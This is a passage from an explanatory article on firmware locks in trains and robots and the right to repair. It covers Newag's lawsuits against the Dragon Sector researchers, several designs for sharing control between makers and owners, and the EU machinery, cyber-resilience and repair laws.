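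Copyright law explains why Newag would concede this. To study the program, the researchers had to decompile it, which means converting its machine code into a form people can read. In the Top System case of 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors, even if that means disabling a function. Newag argues that the researchers only changed a stored value, so they corrected no error and had no need to decompile the program. Woźniak replies that nobody could have known which value to change without studying the program. Newag also says that neither the railway nor SPS had a licence for the control software.

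Newag has brought two civil cases against SPS and the three researchers:

- In Warsaw it wants 6.453 million złoty for copyright infringement and unfair competition. At the first hearing, on 28 August 2024, the judge refused to close the trial to the public.
- In Gdańsk it wants 5.1 million złoty for unfair competition and infringement of personal rights.

The claims total more than $3 million. In July 2025, iFixit, which sells repair tools and campaigns for a right to repair, described both cases as ongoing and mentioned no judgment. Three more trains had locked up the month before. Newag refused to unlock them but later relented.

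In a February 2024 letter to parliament, Poland's national prosecutor described a criminal investigation in Kraków into whether someone misled the users of several dozen Newag trains and caused them financial loss (Prokurator Krajowy, 2024). Newag says that the Polish competition authority declined to open a case in 2022 because it considered the matter a civil dispute. The authority did investigate after Dragon Sector published its findings, according to Gizmodo's *How a Group of Train Hackers Exposed a Right-to-Repair Nightmare*.

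The researchers might have faced greater legal risk in the United States, where breaking a software lock can itself be illegal. iFixit puts the maximum criminal penalty at $500,000 and five years in prison. Campaigners have won exemptions for repairing many products, including phones. In October 2024, US officials extended the repair exemption to equipment that shops use to prepare food but rejected a broader one for industrial machines, which leaves people who repair factory robots with less protection than people who repair phones.

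### Safety and the right to repair

Makers and safety engineers argue that a safety assessment covers a particular combination of hardware and software. If a repairer changes the program that limits a robot arm's speed, earlier tests no longer show how quickly the arm will stop. People working nearby bear the risk without being asked for their consent.

Newag makes this argument about trains. It wants operators to withdraw every train with signs of tampering until a company licensed to use the software has checked it. It also accuses SPS of fitting unsuitable wheels and brake discs on earlier jobs, and says a court confirmed the problem with the discs. In March 2023 it recommended that railways check their control systems and then seal the service ports, which would be a simple form of tamper evidence.

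Repairers and security researchers reply that a lock also stops others from finding or fixing faults in the approved version. The MiR-100 and UR3 robots were on sale with serious flaws, which outsiders found by opening them. If Dragon Sector is right, the unaltered software in Newag's Polish trains stranded passengers.

Locks can also leave owners with unusable robots when a maker fails. In December 2024 Embodied, the American maker of a children's robot called Moxie, announced that it was closing. Moxie needed the company's servers to hold a conversation. Embodied released an update that let owners connect the robot to a replacement server on their own computer. If the company had closed overnight and the robot had accepted only signed updates, nobody could have provided this update.

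Safety is a good reason to reassess a machine after someone changes its control software, but a weaker reason to let only the maker change it, because another qualified engineer could do the assessment with the right documents. Buyers could demand those documents before signing a contract. Woźniak goes further and wants publicly funded machines to come with source code and permission to modify it.

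### Ways to share control

**Owner-installed keys** let the owner choose whose software a device will run. Google allows this on its Pixel phones, which then show a warning at every start. Unlocking the phone to install a key erases its data, so a thief cannot read the data this way. A robot maker using a Jetson could keep its own key in the fuses to protect the bootloader, and let the owner add a key for the operating system. The owner would still be protected against outsiders who had neither key. Bystanders would gain little protection, because the owner could still sign a dangerous program.

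**A permanent "modified" flag** permits changes but makes them visible. Many Samsung phones have a one-time fuse, part of the company's Knox security system, which blows when the phone starts unapproved system software. The phone still works, but it permanently loses functions such as Samsung's payment service, even if the owner restores the original software.

A hospital, an insurer or a second-hand buyer could check such a fuse on a robot. But it would not show whether an owner had removed a speed limit or had stopped the robot sending camera pictures to strangers. Most of the attacks on Unitree's robots would also go unrecorded, because they left the start-up software unchanged. A signed log of every installed version would be more informative, and fairer to an owner who later restored the original software. If the maker disabled essential functions whenever the fuse was blown, the fuse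 would work much like a lock.

With **key escrow**, an independent organisation keeps a copy of the signing key in case the maker closes or stops supporting a robot. Publishing the key would help attackers as much as owners, so the organisation could instead sign updates itself, or release one final update that lets each owner install a new key by pressing a button inside the robot. On a Jetson, the maker could register a separate key for the organisation, but only before selling the robot. Holding keys would also make the organisation a target for thieves.

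Locking only the safety controller would leave owners free to change everything else. This would suit a robot like the MiR-100, which already has a separate safety controller. The UR3e combines its safety and control logic on one circuit board, so its manufacturer would have to ensure that new control software could not affect the safety functions.

For arms and wheeled robots, this seems the most promising compromise, because it restricts owners only where a change could directly hurt someone. It is harder to apply to a walking humanoid, because balance depends on the motion software, and a bad change could make the robot fall on someone even if every joint stayed within its limits. Speed limits also would not stop an AI model from planning something dangerous, such as handing a knife to a child.

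### What the EU's safety and security laws require

Two EU regulations deal with altered firmware, while a directive on repair restricts some of the locks that makers might use to prevent it.

| Law | Applies from | Main requirements | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Protect safety software and record changes | Covered |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties | Prevent unauthorised changes, fix flaws and provide updates | Most are covered |
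| Repair Directive | 31 July 2026 | Offer repairs and do not obstruct them without good reason | Not on the current list |

Under the Machinery Regulation, the maker must identify the software and data that a machine needs to meet the safety rules, and protect them "adequately" against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software it has installed, and must collect evidence of changes to its software or settings, whether legitimate or not. A log of safety software installed after the sale must cover five years. Authorities can demand this log to check that the machine complies, but the regulation does not give repairers or injured people the same right.

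The regulation allows people other than the manufacturer to modify a machine. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the modified machine. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require further protective measures. Ordinary repairs do not transfer these duties.

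The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that can connect to another device or a network. It requires them to protect their programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user". This wording favours owners more than a rule based on the maker's permission would, but it doesn't oblige makers to let owners install their own software. Products must also record security-related activity, and users can opt out of this recording but not out of the log required by the Machinery Regulation.

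Makers will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The support period should reflect how long the product is likely to stay in use, but a robot that works for 15 years could still outlast it. The act's non-binding introduction suggests that makers consider releasing the source code when support ends. Since September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product.

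Neither regulation requires a hardware root of trust. A maker can choose other protections, such as passwords and software checks, if its risk assessment justifies them. European standards bodies have drafted a standard, EN 50742, to explain how machine makers can protect against corruption. Hardware would still make some of the required evidence more reliable, since an intruder with root access could edit a log that only the main Linux system protects. The Cyber Resilience Act sets stricter assessment rules for secure elements and tamper-resistant chips, but does not require robot makers to use them.

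### How repair law pulls the other way

The Repair Directive forbids manufacturers from using contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct repairs, unless they have legitimate and objective reasons, such as protecting intellectual property. Manufacturers also may not prevent independent repairers from using second-hand or compatible parts that meet the legal requirements. These rules apply to listed consumer goods, including washing machines, phones and electric bicycles.

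Robots are not on the directive's list. Because the directive protects consumers, adding them would not help a factory that owns a UR3. Phones also have separate EU design rules on repair, which took effect in June 2025. iFixit's *Consumer Rights* calls those rules an improvement, but one weakened by compromise.

If the EU added household robots to the list, makers would have to satisfy both kinds of law. A robot might, for example, reject a second-hand knee motor because the motor's chip lacked the right key. The maker could defend this as protection against corrupted safety software, while a repairer could call it an illegal obstacle. A procedure that let any qualified workshop test the motor, register it and record the change could satisfy both kinds of law, but current EU law does not require robot makers to offer one.
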